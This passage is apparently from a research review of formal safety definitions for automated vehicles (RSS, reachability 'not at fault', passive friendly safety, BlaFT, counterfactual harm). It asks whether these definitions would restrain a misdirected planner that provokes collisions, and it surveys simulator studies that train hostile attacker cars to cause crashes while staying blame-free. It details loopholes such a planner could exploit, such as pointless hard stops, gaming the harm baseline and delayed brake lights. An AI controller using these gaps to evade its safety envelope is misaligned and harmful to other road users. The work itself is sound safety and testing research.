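RSS, as Mobileye applies it, permits a pointless emergency stop in front of a close follower. Other formal definitions of safety divide responsibility for avoiding a collision differently, and some require the ego vehicle to leave other road users room to act. None of the research on these definitions covers a planner that seeks a collision, so judging them means applying each one to the braking examples.

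Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, express the main definitions in one mathematical framework, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It treats an encounter as a game between vehicle A, which tries to avoid a collision, and vehicle B. Let $z$ stand for the positions and speeds of both, and $\ell(z)$ for the distance between them, which is negative if they overlap. In simplified form, the value of the game over the next $T$ seconds is the smallest distance that occurs when A chooses its controls $u_A$ to keep that distance large and B chooses $u_B$ to make it small:

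$$V(z)=\max_{u_A}\,\min_{u_B}\,\min_{0\le s\le T}\,\ell(z(s))$$

The state is unsafe if $V(z)$ is negative. Other definitions follow from changing B's aim or the moves open to each vehicle.

| Definition | A state is unsafe if | Assumption about B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | B can force a collision whatever A does | B may try to crash |
| Forward reachable sets | Some possible motions of A and B lead to a collision | B may do anything physically possible |
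| Safety Force Field (Nvidia) | Some pair of stopping procedures leads to a collision | B carries out one of its stopping procedures |
| RSS | A and B collide although both brake at fixed rates | B brakes at the fixed rate |
| Contingency safety | A cannot stop without a collision | B moves as predicted |

All five definitions cover only collisions between A and B, not whether A's manoeuvre will push B into a third car. Leung and colleagues note that current safety concepts deal with vehicles in pairs. Their framework does have room for more protection. In one of their examples, A merges in front of a faster car, and they limit how hard that car can brake and steer in the model, so A must leave it more space. Assuming that other drivers can do little is thus a formal way of protecting them. They also suggest reshaping $\ell$ so that more severe collisions, such as head-on ones, count as worse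 than others.

### "Not at fault" in reachability-based planning

A reachability-based planner computes everywhere a manoeuvre could take the vehicle, then picks a manoeuvre that stays clear of other road users. *REFINE* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2022) presents such a planner for cars. It defines the ego vehicle as "not at fault" if it has stopped, or if it never collides with anything while moving. This is a technical term, like "responsibility" in RSS. The definition excludes collisions while the vehicle is stopped because nobody can prevent others from driving into a parked car.

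Each plan consists of a driving manoeuvre followed by braking to a standstill. While the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre, the planner looks for the next plan. If it finds none in time, the vehicle brakes to a standstill as set out in the current plan, which the planner has already checked.

The definition can classify two similar crashes in opposite ways. Suppose again that the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s, with an attentive driver 30 metres behind. It stops after 3.1 seconds and the follower hits it 0.4 seconds later, so the ego vehicle is not at fault. If the follower had been 20 metres behind, the collision would have happened while the ego vehicle was still moving at 3.7 m/s, and the same braking would have violated the definition. The difference in speed at impact would have been 11.3 m/s instead of 9.8 m/s, which is not much worse.

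The planner also has to predict what the follower will do. If it expected the driver 30 metres behind to hold a constant speed, any stop at up to 10 m/s² would end in a collision while the ego vehicle was still moving. No plan would qualify, since every plan ends in a stop. A workable prediction must therefore assume that the follower brakes, which is a judgement about how followers should respond to the car ahead. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) reports a similar step by Althoff and colleagues, who compute the areas that other road users could reach but exclude behaviour that would make the other road user solely responsible for an accident.

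Liu and colleagues write that their method could accommodate a stricter definition, in which the ego vehicle must also leave surrounding vehicles enough time to stop safely, but they use the simpler one. Michaux, Chen and colleagues (2024) also use the simpler definition for the faster planner they present in *Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions*. They acknowledge that stopping may sometimes be unsafe and list two alternatives, which are the stricter definition and a requirement that the vehicle's final position lie in an invariant set, meaning a set of states that the vehicle can remain in.

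### Passive and passive friendly safety

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) had already treated the stricter idea formally in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove several safety properties of mobile robots. Their formulas use symbols for speeds and braking rates, so they apply to cars as well as slow indoor robots.

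*Passive safety* means that the robot never touches anything while it is moving, which is essentially the "not at fault" rule. Mitsch and colleagues point out that it allows a robot to "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", where others cannot avoid hitting it. *Passive friendly safety*, a notion they take from earlier work by Maček and others, adds a condition for the moment when the robot has stopped. Its distance $d$ from any moving obstacle must satisfy

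$$d > \frac{V^2}{2b_o} + \tau V$$

where $V$ is the obstacle's highest speed, $\tau$ its longest reaction time and $b_o$ the weakest braking it can be relied on to achieve. The obstacle covers $\tau V$ before it reacts and $V^2/(2b_o)$ while it brakes. For a car at 25 m/s whose driver reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s², the condition requires 25 + 52 = 77 metres. A vehicle that halts 50 metres in front of this car satisfies passive safety but not passive friendly safety.

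The proof shows that every permitted action of the robot preserves the distance, and that from this distance the obstacle has at least one way to stop without a collision. It does not show that a real driver will stop in time. If the obstacle fails to stop, Mitsch and colleagues blame the obstacle and still count the robot as safe. The guarantee therefore still relies on blame, although the robot must first keep the required distance. That distance depends on the assumed values. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, it grows from 77 to 115 metres. A misdirected planner that could recognise distracted drivers could stop in front of one at a distance that satisfies the proof but is too short for that driver to avoid a collision.

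Taken literally, the condition rules out both braking provocations. It accounts for a follower who continues at 25 m/s until the ego vehicle has stopped. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by 39 metres in that time, and the condition requires the follower to be at least 116 metres behind when braking starts. In the examples, the nearest follower was 30, 50 or 80 metres behind.

But a car on a motorway cannot obey this rule. The verified controller may accelerate or choose a new path only if its distance from every obstacle exceeds

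$$\left(\frac{v+u}{2}\,\varepsilon+\frac{u^2}{2b}\right)+V\left(\varepsilon+\frac{u}{b}\right)+V\left(\tau+\frac{V}{2b_o}\right),\qquad u=v+A\varepsilon$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $b$ its braking, $A$ its maximum acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the time between its decisions. The first bracket is the distance the robot covers if it accelerates to speed $u$ before its next decision and then brakes to a halt. The next term is how far the obstacle can travel in that time, and the last is the distance the obstacle needs to stop. With the ego vehicle as the robot and another car as the obstacle, both travelling at 25 m/s, the distance is about 200 metres if the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and decides ten times a second. The formula treats an obstacle behind the robot like one in front. With a car 150 metres behind it, the ego vehicle would have to brake to a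 standstill in its lane, which is a hazard for that car.

Mitsch and colleagues describe a similar problem for passive safety, where an obstacle close behind can force the robot to stop even though it could drive away. They propose passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for what it can see in a field of view centred on its direction of travel, and they consider this suitable for roads with lanes. If something outside that field hits the robot from behind, the other party is at fault, so a close follower is again unprotected.

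Mitsch and colleagues note that designers can compromise by replacing the worst-case bounds with better information about the current situation. Suppose the ego vehicle checks each follower's actual speed and braking when the ego vehicle comes to rest. In the 30-metre example, the follower is then 4.5 metres away and travelling at 12 m/s. It needs another 12.5 metres to stop, so the rule would have forbidden the ego vehicle from stopping.

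In the three-car example, however, the rule permits the ego vehicle to stop even though the last car then hits the car in between. When the ego vehicle stops, the first follower is 24 metres away and needs 12.5 metres to stop. The last car is 35 metres away and needs 28, so both have room to stop before they reach the ego vehicle. A rule that measures only distances from the ego vehicle does not prevent third-party collisions of this kind.

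Calculations for indoor robots show how much these guarantees restrict mobility. Mitsch and colleagues consider a robot in a corridor, 1.25 metres from the nearest obstacle, that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. Its top speed is 1.48 m/s if obstacles stand still. Under passive safety, with obstacles that move at up to 1 m/s, the limit falls to 0.77 m/s. Under passive friendly safety, it falls to 0.13 m/s if the obstacle also brakes at 1 m/s² and takes half a second to react. In a doorway with 0.25 metres of clearance, a passively safe robot can pass at 0.12 m/s, but a passive friendly one cannot pass because the obstacle alone needs a metre to stop.

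Each condition takes only a few arithmetic operations to evaluate, so computing time is not an obstacle. For passive safety, the paper also derives a monitor that checks every command from an unverified controller against the proved model. An envelope could use such a monitor.

### The driver ahead and the driver behind

Protecting the follower is hardest when the ego vehicle has to brake for a vehicle ahead. *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* (Qi, 2024, *IEEE Open Journal of Intelligent Transportation Systems*) studies this case. If human drivers ignore the safety rules, an automated vehicle that follows RSS may have to choose between hitting the car ahead and being hit by the car behind. Qi extends this dilemma to a line of any number of vehicles and calls the result a "polylemma", in which one vehicle's violation makes at least one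 crash between neighbours inevitable and the vehicles can affect only which pair collides.

No braking rule can resolve a polylemma once it exists, so Qi proposes a driving strategy that avoids creating one. The automated vehicle keeps extra distance from the car ahead and prepares to slow down moderately, so that a human driver's mistake does not force it into an emergency stop.

Under the RSS formula, with the parameters of the braking examples, a safe distance of 78 metres lets the ego vehicle stop in time by braking at 4 m/s². Limiting braking to 3 m/s² increases the distance to 108 metres. At that distance, a ban on braking harder than 3 m/s² in front of a close follower no longer causes the conflict of duties described in Remark 1, unless another car moves into the gap.

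Longer gaps reduce road capacity. Allowing 5 metres for each car, a lane moving at 25 m/s with 78-metre gaps would carry about 1,080 vehicles an hour. Gaps of 108 metres would cut that by 27%, to about 790. Qi also finds a loss of capacity, which varies with the speed of the surrounding traffic. He estimates from recorded vehicle trajectories that the strategy would reduce the risk from human error by 80% if half of all vehicles used it. The reduction is more than proportional, perhaps because each vehicle using the strategy affects two pairs of neighbours. If half the vehicles in a lane use it and their order is random, three quarters of neighbouring pairs include at least one of them.

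This estimate assumes that vehicles use the extra space to brake gently. A misdirected planner could keep 108 metres behind the car ahead and still brake at 8 m/s². The strategy would restrain such a planner only if the envelope enforced both the longer gap and a limit on unnecessary braking.

### Blame-free vehicles

In *Blame-Free Motion Planning in Hybrid Traffic*, Park, Andert and Shrivastava take the opposite approach and make freedom from blame the explicit aim. Their rules, called BlaFT, give each vehicle two zones along its path. The crash envelope covers the distance the vehicle needs to stop with maximum braking, and the response envelope covers the longer distance it needs with ordinary braking. Two vehicles are in a "crash state" if their crash envelopes overlap. The planner tries to act earlier, when only their response envelopes overlap.

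Park and colleagues base their definition of blame on tort law. A vehicle is to blame if it caused the accident or was negligent. They equate causing the accident with lacking the right of way, and they call a vehicle negligent if overlapping response envelopes gave it a warning before the crash state. But the last step of their derivation drops the negligence condition, so a vehicle is blame-free whenever it is in a safe state or has the right of way.

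An automated vehicle has ample warning of a car that has stayed 30 metres behind it for a minute, so the negligence condition might have counted against a pointless stop. The final definition does not, because a vehicle has the right of way over anyone who approaches from behind in its own lane. The collision check also ignores such followers. When the ego vehicle stays in its lane, the check covers only vehicles ahead. During a lane change, it also covers vehicles behind in other lanes, but not those behind in the same lane.

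The published algorithm favours hard braking. If it detects a possible collision, it tries different accelerations, starting with maximum braking at 7 m/s², and accepts the first one that removes the conflict, even if a gentler option would also work. The order is meant to limit damage, but nothing in the search protects the driver behind. A planner with no harmful goal could therefore provoke a rear-end collision by following this algorithm.

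Park and colleagues prove that no accidents occur if every vehicle follows BlaFT, and that in mixed traffic a BlaFT vehicle is always blame-free by their definition. They also simulated 30 vehicles on a loop of urban road, with human drivers who sometimes made mistakes, and ran each setting ten times for 30 minutes. As BlaFT vehicles replaced human drivers, collisions fell roughly in proportion and reached zero when no human drivers were left.

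A proportional fall in collisions is about what one would expect if each remaining human driver kept crashing at the same rate, so it is weak evidence that BlaFT protects other people. The authors do report a slightly steeper fall when most vehicles use BlaFT, and they attribute it to those vehicles' predictable driving, which helps the human drivers behind them.

The simulations also show a trade-off between efficiency and the follower's safety. With a speed limit of 25 m/s, delays fell by 34% when BlaFT vehicles planned to brake at 7 m/s² and by 25% when they planned to brake at 4.5 m/s². At 2 m/s², delays changed little compared with human traffic. Vehicles that plan to brake harder can drive closer together, but harder braking leaves a human follower less time to react. Park and colleagues call BlaFT's distances "over-conservative" and leave open how much blame automated vehicles should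 accept in exchange for smoother cooperation.

### Preventive braking in the car behind

Another approach is to equip the surrounding cars to avoid collisions that the ego vehicle might provoke, rather than limiting the ego vehicle. Mobileye's proposed automatic preventive braking for human-driven cars would do this, although its purpose is to prevent ordinary accidents.

Existing emergency braking systems act on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, and typically intervene when it falls below about 2 seconds. *Vision Zero* gives the example of a car travelling at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s. The system would not act until the gap was 2 centimetres, and if the front car braked suddenly, it would probably react too late. Some systems also brake at 1.5 g, which is hard enough that the driver behind may hit the car.

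Preventive braking starts as soon as the distance becomes unsafe under RSS, even if both cars are travelling at the same speed, and ends once the gap is safe again. If the deceleration increases at 2 m/s³ up to a maximum of 4 m/s², the paper's formula gives a safe distance of about 63 metres at 25 m/s. The driver who wanted to follow at 30 metres would therefore be farther back before the ego vehicle did anything. If all the cars in the three-car example had the system, it would also protect the last driver, unlike rules on the ego vehicle's distance from each follower.

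Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present this system as a way to reduce accidents without sacrificing traffic flow. They compare it with measures such as lower speed limits, and expect existing emergency-braking hardware to be enough for the first stage. But larger gaps between vehicles reduce the number a lane can carry. At 25 m/s, a lane could in principle carry about 2,570 vehicles an hour if every driver kept 30 metres behind the next car, but only about 1,320 with gaps of 63 metres. The loss on real roads would be smaller because many drivers already leave more than 30 metres. Drivers in dense traffic might still dislike the larger gaps, and the proposal allows them to switch the system off.

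Preventive braking runs in other road users' cars, so tampering with the ego vehicle cannot disable it. This gives it an advantage over any rule inside the ego vehicle as a defence against a misdirected planner. However, it does not restrict the ego vehicle's conduct, and it protects only people whose cars have the system. Its first stage covers only front-to-rear crashes, so it would not help a driver who swerves around a stationary ego vehicle and hits someone in the next lane.

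### Measures that do not depend on blame

Another approach is to measure directly what the ego vehicle's conduct does to other people. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, do this in the reverse direction, by measuring how much each road user threatens the automated vehicle. They count the safe paths open to the vehicle, remove one road user from the scene and count again. The safety threat indicator for road user $i$ is

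$$\rho^{(i)}=\frac{|Z^{/i}|-|Z|}{|Z^{\varnothing}|}$$

where $Z$ is the set of safe paths with everyone present, $Z^{/i}$ the set without road user $i$, and $Z^{\varnothing}$ the set on an empty road. A value of 0 means that $i$ takes away no options, and 1 means that $i$ takes away all of them. In recorded traffic, at least 90% of road users scored 0. Jha and colleagues also used the indicator to train a controller that overrides the vehicle's usual driving software when options are running out. In 1,000 simulated scenarios in which another car cut in, the controller reduced the number with accidents from 565 to 128.

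With the roles reversed, the indicator would measure the threat the ego vehicle poses to nearby drivers. One would remove the ego vehicle and count how many options each driver regains. The vehicle's absence is an easy baseline to define, but it is too strict as a standard of conduct because any car on a busy road takes up space that others could use.

*Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility in Multi-Agent Spatial Interactions*, by George and colleagues (2023), uses a different baseline. It compares the options one agent has after another agent's actual move with those it would have had after a prescribed move, which represents the norm for the situation. The paper demonstrates the measure in a grid world, a simulation in which agents move between squares, which is very different from traffic at motorway speeds.

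To apply this kind of measure to the 30-metre example, suppose the prescribed move is to hold a steady speed, and the follower's options are all braking rates from 0 to 8 m/s² after a 1-second reaction time. All of these options avoid a collision if the ego vehicle holds its speed, but only the harder braking rates do if the ego vehicle brakes.

| Braking by the ego vehicle | Braking the follower needs | Share of the follower's options lost |
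|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 36% |
| 6 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² | 68% |
| 8 m/s² | 7.1 m/s² | 89% |
| 10 m/s² | 8.6 m/s² | 100% |

RSS treats the first three rows alike, whereas this measure rises steadily with the danger to the follower. However, the measure does not yet distinguish a stop for a child from a stop for no reason. A fixed cap of, say, 50% would forbid both and bring back the conflict with the vehicle's duties to people ahead. One solution is to change the prescribed move to the gentlest braking that meets those duties. The measure would then count only options lost through unnecessary braking, and an envelope could limit that loss without making the vehicle less safe for people in front.

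Definitions of harm go a step further, because they compare outcomes instead of options. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), define the harm of an action $a$ relative to a default action $\bar a$. If $U_a$ is the value of the outcome that follows from $a$, and $U_{\bar a}$ the value of the outcome that would have followed from the default in the same circumstances, the expected harm is

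$$h(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\;U_{\bar a}-U_a\}\right]$$

If the default is to hold a steady speed, the pointless stop at 8 m/s² causes harm equal to the full damage of the resulting crash, even if the follower was much too close. The same is true in the three-car example, although nobody touches the ego vehicle. A stop that saves a child's life but leads to a minor rear-end collision causes no harm, provided $U$ covers everyone involved, because holding speed would have been worse. The definition can therefore be used to distinguish a pointless stop from a life-saving one, which RSS does not do.

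*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, uses a default level of wellbeing in place of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for them than both this level and the outcome of some alternative action. If the default is to arrive uninjured, both the ego vehicle's stop and the follower's short gap can count as causes of harm in the same crash. This makes the definition better suited to provoked collisions than a rule that assigns responsibility to whoever broke a limit.

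A misdirected planner could exploit the choice of baseline. If the comparison starts at the moment of braking, the planner could first create a situation that requires hard braking, for example by moving late into a lane with a stationary queue ahead. The stop itself would then count as harmless. Detecting this would require starting the comparison before the lane change, but a comparison over a longer period depends more on predictions.

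Computing speed is another constraint. Counting safe paths exactly is intractable. With a conventional path planner, Jha and colleagues needed 2.37 seconds to check whether the vehicle could reach one nearby position with one road user removed. A neural network reduced this to 5.7 milliseconds, fast enough to make real-time use plausible. But on recorded traffic, 17% of the positions the network classed as reachable were actually unreachable, and it missed 13% of the reachable positions. A reversed indicator would have to repeat the calculation for every nearby driver, using estimates of what each can see and do. An envelope built on it would also lose the main advantage of the simple formulas, which is that engineers can prove they hold.

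Measures of harm require even more information, including the probability of each reaction and the injuries that would follow. A model of driver behaviour could supply these, but its errors would matter most for the unusual manoeuvres that a misdirected planner might choose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw the same weakness in simulators.

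## Simulated vehicles trained to make others crash

In a simulator, researchers can give a driving program a hostile goal and count the crashes that follow. Several groups have done this to test automated vehicles. The hostile program drives a surrounding car, the attacker, and the automated vehicle under test is the victim, which reverses the roles in the braking examples. If the victim crashes and is at fault under the rules, the researchers have found a weakness in its software. The same crash is also a provoked collision, in which the attacker corresponds to an ego vehicle with a misdirected planner.

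### An attacker rewarded when the victim is to blame

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the experiment closest to the question. They trained an attacker on a simulated three-lane highway to make an automated vehicle crash, and rewarded the attacker only when the automated vehicle was mainly responsible under a simplified version of RSS.

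The victim's planner had already learned, by reinforcement learning, to stay in its lane, keep a safe distance and drive as fast as the limit allowed. A separate check could replace its chosen action with a safer one. The attacker started near the victim and could see the victim's position, speed and current action, as well as the six nearest other cars. It had no access to the victim's planner. It practised for 100,000 episodes, with the following rewards for a crash:

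| Who was responsible | Responsible car did not try to avoid the crash | Responsible car tried |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | +1 | +0.5 |
| Both cars, but mainly the victim | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Another car, such as the attacker | −1 | −0.5 |

The attacker earned the reward even if the victim hit some other car. It also lost 0.05 points every second, which taught it to cause a crash quickly.

The simulator assigned responsibility based only on the last moment before impact. If neither car was crossing a lane line, the rear car was responsible. If one car was moving into the other's lane, the car changing lanes was responsible. If both were moving into the middle lane from opposite sides, they shared responsibility, but the car coming from the left bore most of it, a rule Zhang and colleagues took from Chinese traffic law.

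They then tested the victim in a million episodes per condition, each lasting up to 200 seconds.

| Cars in the simulation | Victim-fault crashes without the attacker | Victim-fault crashes with the attacker | Of these, crashes in which nobody hit the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 1,172 | 96 |
| 15 | 69 | 755 | 45 |
| 20 | 45 | 677 | 55 |

With 10 cars, the attacker multiplied crashes that were the victim's fault by 23, to about 0.12% of episodes. A million episodes amount to up to 55,600 hours of driving, so the victim caused a crash at least once every 47 hours near the attacker, compared with about once every 1,090 hours without it. Even one crash every 1,090 hours would be very poor for a human driver.

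The evidence is weaker for crashes without contact with the attacker, which are the nearest equivalent of third-party collisions. When the attacker was added, crashes between the victim and ordinary cars rose from 51 to 96 in the 10-car condition and from 45 to 55 in the 20-car condition, but fell from 69 to 45 in the 15-car condition. The victim always tried to avoid crashing when there was no attacker, but with the attacker present it hit ordinary cars without trying to avoid them 35, 19 and 48 times in the 10-, 15- and 20-car conditions. The attacker therefore probably provoked some of these crashes.

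The simplified blame rule also assigns the attacker less blame than RSS would. In 513 of the 1,172 crashes, both cars were moving into the middle lane. RSS would normally hold both responsible, and an RSS envelope would have stopped the attacker's sideways movement. In another 425, the victim ran into the car ahead. Some of these may have followed a reckless cut-in, which a check of only the last moment would miss if the attacker had already completed its lane change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the part of RSS that traces blame back to when the danger began. In the same condition, the attacker was responsible for 656 further crashes with the victim, counting only those it tried to avoid. A compliant attacker would have caused fewer crashes, but the experiment cannot show how many fewer.

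Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the attacker's success to the victim's training, which penalized every collision equally, whoever was to blame. In one episode, the victim could either hit the car ahead or be hit from behind, much as in Qi's dilemma, and it hit the car ahead. If its training had taken blame into account, the victim might have let the car behind hit it instead, which would have improved its fault record without preventing a crash.

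### Would a careful driver have avoided it?

Another way to assign responsibility is to replay the crash with a better driver in the victim's place. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rewound each simulated collision by two seconds and tried other settings for the victim's planner. If none prevented the crash, they substituted a planner trained to avoid collisions. The surrounding cars drove in varied ways but were not trying to cause crashes. With the most varied set of drivers, the victim had 235 collisions in 15,000 tests at a crossing, and neither method could avoid 80 of them.

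Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, combine a test of this kind with a hostile driver. Their system, CARS, works in three steps:

1. *Choosing the attacker.* Ten times a second, a classifier scores every surrounding car on 13 features, such as its distance from the victim and how fast it is approaching. The top-scoring car becomes the attacker, and another car takes over only if it scores highest for five steps in a row. Between 12% and 16% of runs needed such a switch.
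2. *Driving it.* A generative model trained on recorded traffic proposes the attacker's movements over the next two seconds. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model, with rewards for closing in on the victim and a bonus for hitting it.
3. *Attributing the crash.* The simulator replays the attacker's movements exactly, while a reference driver model controls the victim's speed along its original path. If the reference driver avoids the collision, CARS attributes the crash to the tested vehicle.

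Xiao and colleagues write that CARS optimizes the attacker for attributable collisions, but the reward in the second step has no term for attribution. The replay only classifies the crashes afterwards.

The idea of a reference driver comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and judges a system against a "careful and competent" driver. According to Xiao and colleagues, the regulation prescribes the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), which they use as their main reference. It calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The first, $P$, measures how far the driver would be from stopping in time if the car ahead braked at 7 m/s². The second, $C$, measures how close a collision is at the cars' current speeds and accelerations. The model then brakes, in m/s², at

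$$b=\begin{cases}4+2C & \text{if } C>0\\ 4P & \text{if } C=0\end{cases}$$

so it brakes gently as a precaution and harder as a collision approaches, up to 6 m/s². It reacts after 0.75 seconds and takes about another half second to reach full braking. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, $P$ rises from 0 at a gap of 56 metres to 1 at 28 metres. The RSS safe distance in the braking examples was 78 metres.

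Xiao and colleagues repeat the test with two other reference drivers. One is CC-JP, a careful-driver model from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, and the other brakes according to RSS. The main experiment uses nuScenes, a dataset of city traffic recorded in Boston and Singapore. The table gives the share of collisions each reference driver would have avoided.

| Tested planner and traffic | FSM | CC-JP | RSS |
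|---|---|---|---|
| Main planner, nuScenes | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Simpler planner of the same type, nuScenes | 87.8% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| CTG, a planner with a different design, nuScenes | 86.0% | 80.0% | 92.4% |
| Main planner, Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Main planner, a German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

In the main experiment, all three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the 408 collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2%. Results were worse at the roundabout, where the reference drivers' inability to steer matters more. Three other methods of generating crashes did much worse on the FSM test, with 7% to 45% of their crashes attributable, so a careful driver could not have avoided most of them by braking.

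"Attributable" here means that a careful driver would have avoided the crash, even if the attacker drove unlawfully. CARS limits the attacker's acceleration to what is physically plausible but does not impose traffic rules. The resulting crashes include cars drifting over a lane line and hitting the victim almost side-on. A careful driver might have braked in time, so CARS can attribute such a crash to the victim even though the attacker broke the lateral limits of RSS. The 97.1% therefore shows that a victim braking by RSS would usually have escaped, but it does not measure how often RSS would have cleared the attacker.

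These figures are also shares of collisions, not of encounters, so they do not show how often the attacker succeeded. The victim was not a strong driver. In 129 of the 362 collisions attributable under FSM, the reference driver needed only comfortable braking to avoid the crash.

The replay is also easier than the original encounter, because the attacker repeats its recorded movements and cannot react when the reference driver slows down. Nishiyama and colleagues reran the surrounding cars' planners after each change, so those cars could react. Using the same method with a hostile planner would be a stricter test of whether a careful driver could escape.

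Reference drivers can be more lenient than RSS towards a close follower. FSM, as CARS uses it, responds only to slower cars moving sideways into the driver's path, so it does not cover the pointless stop within a lane. But suppose a driver with FSM's reaction time and maximum braking is 30 metres behind the ego vehicle when it brakes from 25 m/s at 8 m/s². This driver would need about 38 metres to avoid a collision, so the follower would not be at fault in a replay that started when the ego vehicle braked, but would be under RSS. If the replay started earlier and let the reference driver choose the gap, the follower could be at fault there too.

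Xiao and colleagues replace only the victim in their replays, but CARS could also test for provocation by replacing the attacker. The simulator would keep the victim's own planner and put a careful driver in the attacker's car. If the crash no longer happened, the attacker's conduct would have contributed to it, whether or not the victim could also have avoided it. Either replacement would probably prevent many of the crashes, since both cars can contribute to the same collision.

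### Attackers that must obey traffic rules

Capito, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety*, restrict the attacker's conduct directly, limiting its speed, acceleration and position so that it respects traffic rules and the usual conventions about fault. Their attacker solves a game like the worst-case one in the previous section, rather than learning from thousands of crashes. It looks up to two seconds ahead for a sequence of moves that brings it dangerously close to the victim whatever the victim does. If there is none, it predicts the victim's path and moves to meet it.

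Their attacker could not plan to brake harder than 1.7 m/s², about a fifth of the 8 m/s² allowed in the braking examples. In one run, it still made a following car crash about 12 seconds after the start. In a slightly different setup, the victim escaped by accelerating at 2.6 m/s² during a lane change, much harder than the attacker's planning allowed for. Victims with cautious settings typically avoided a crash, although in one run the attacker kept blocking one of them. These worked examples show that gentle driving can provoke a collision with a less cautious follower, but not how often it does.

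*Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) describes ACERO, a system that searches for manoeuvres that seem innocent but make a victim vehicle crash or break a safety requirement. It found 219 that worked against openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and 122 against Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles. In 57.8% of the 341 cases the victim hit a vehicle other than the attacker's, in 8.5% a pedestrian or cyclist, and in 7% a fixed object. The search was set up so that the attacker itself never crashed.

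The attacker had to meet seven constraints. It had to:

- obey signals and speed limits;
- drive on the correct side of the road;
- never brake and accelerate at the same time;
- use no more than 60% of full braking, acceleration or steering;
- avoid all collisions;
- keep a safe distance from the car ahead;
- keep a safe distance when changing lanes.

ACERO tries each possible command in the simulator, rewinds, and discards the command if it broke a constraint. From the remaining commands, it picks the one that brings the victim closest to breaking a safety requirement. This resembles a hostile planner with a safety envelope beneath it, except that the envelope enforces these seven constraints instead of RSS.

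Some of the constraints are stricter than RSS and others are looser. Song and colleagues included the 60% limit partly to prevent sudden braking in front of a follower, whereas RSS permits braking up to $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. Their attacks still worked, so a ban on hard braking would not by itself stop a planner from provoking crashes. Their safe-distance constraint is looser than RSS because it uses time to collision, which is infinite when two cars travel at the same speed. An attacker could therefore follow another car much more closely than RSS allows.

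The attacks also depended on faults in the victims' software. In one case, the attacker's car hid a bend from openpilot's camera for about a second, and the victim drove off the road into a wall. Song and colleagues think a human driver would have seen the bend beforehand and driven more cautiously while the view was blocked. The case shows that an attacker can cause a serious crash without breaking the rules, but it is weak evidence of how people would respond to the attacker's car.

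*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses several hostile cars with different roles. One car creates the conflict and is the only one allowed to collide with the victim. Up to two support cars block the victim's escape routes or pressure it from behind. The program rejects any scenario that breaks traffic rules or physical limits, or in which a support car crashes.

The attack succeeded in 92.6% of scenarios without the rule and physical limits and 92.4% with them, so obeying the rules barely lowered the attackers' success rate. But in these tests the victim repeated a recorded drive and could not brake or swerve, which makes a lawful-looking collision much easier to arrange.

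The support cars are the more relevant part of the design because they contribute to a crash by taking away the victim's options, without taking part in the collision. The measures of lost options in the previous section would detect this contribution.

### One hostile car at the head of a line

In the three-car example, a sudden stop caused a crash between two followers. Groza (2017), in *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour*, gives a formula for longer lines of traffic. If all cars travel at speed $v$ with gaps of $b$, and each driver takes a time $\delta$ to react to the car directly ahead, the number of cars that crash, $\lambda$, satisfies

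$$\lambda<\frac{v^2/(2\mu g)}{b-v\delta}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The numerator is each car's braking distance. The denominator is the part of the gap left after the driver has reacted. Reaction times add up along the line, so each car starts braking $\delta$ later than the one ahead, but it also has one more gap in which to stop.

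Groza uses a speed of 130 km/h, two-second gaps, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.7. With these values, five cars crash. If every driver reacts 0.4 seconds later, the number rises to 26. As the reaction time approaches two seconds, drivers use up nearly the whole gap before braking, and the number of crashed cars grows without limit. The formula is pessimistic because it treats the obstacle at the front as stationary and assumes that drivers watch only the car ahead. Still, it shows how a minor pile-up can become a very large one if every driver reacts slightly later.

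Groza's attacker tampers with the cars' electronics, for example by delaying their brake lights or making speedometers read too low. RSS has no rule about brake lights, so a car whose lights come on late can still comply. In the 30-metre example, the follower stopped 5 metres short. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and late brake lights delay the follower's reaction by 0.4 seconds, the follower instead hits the ego vehicle at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h).

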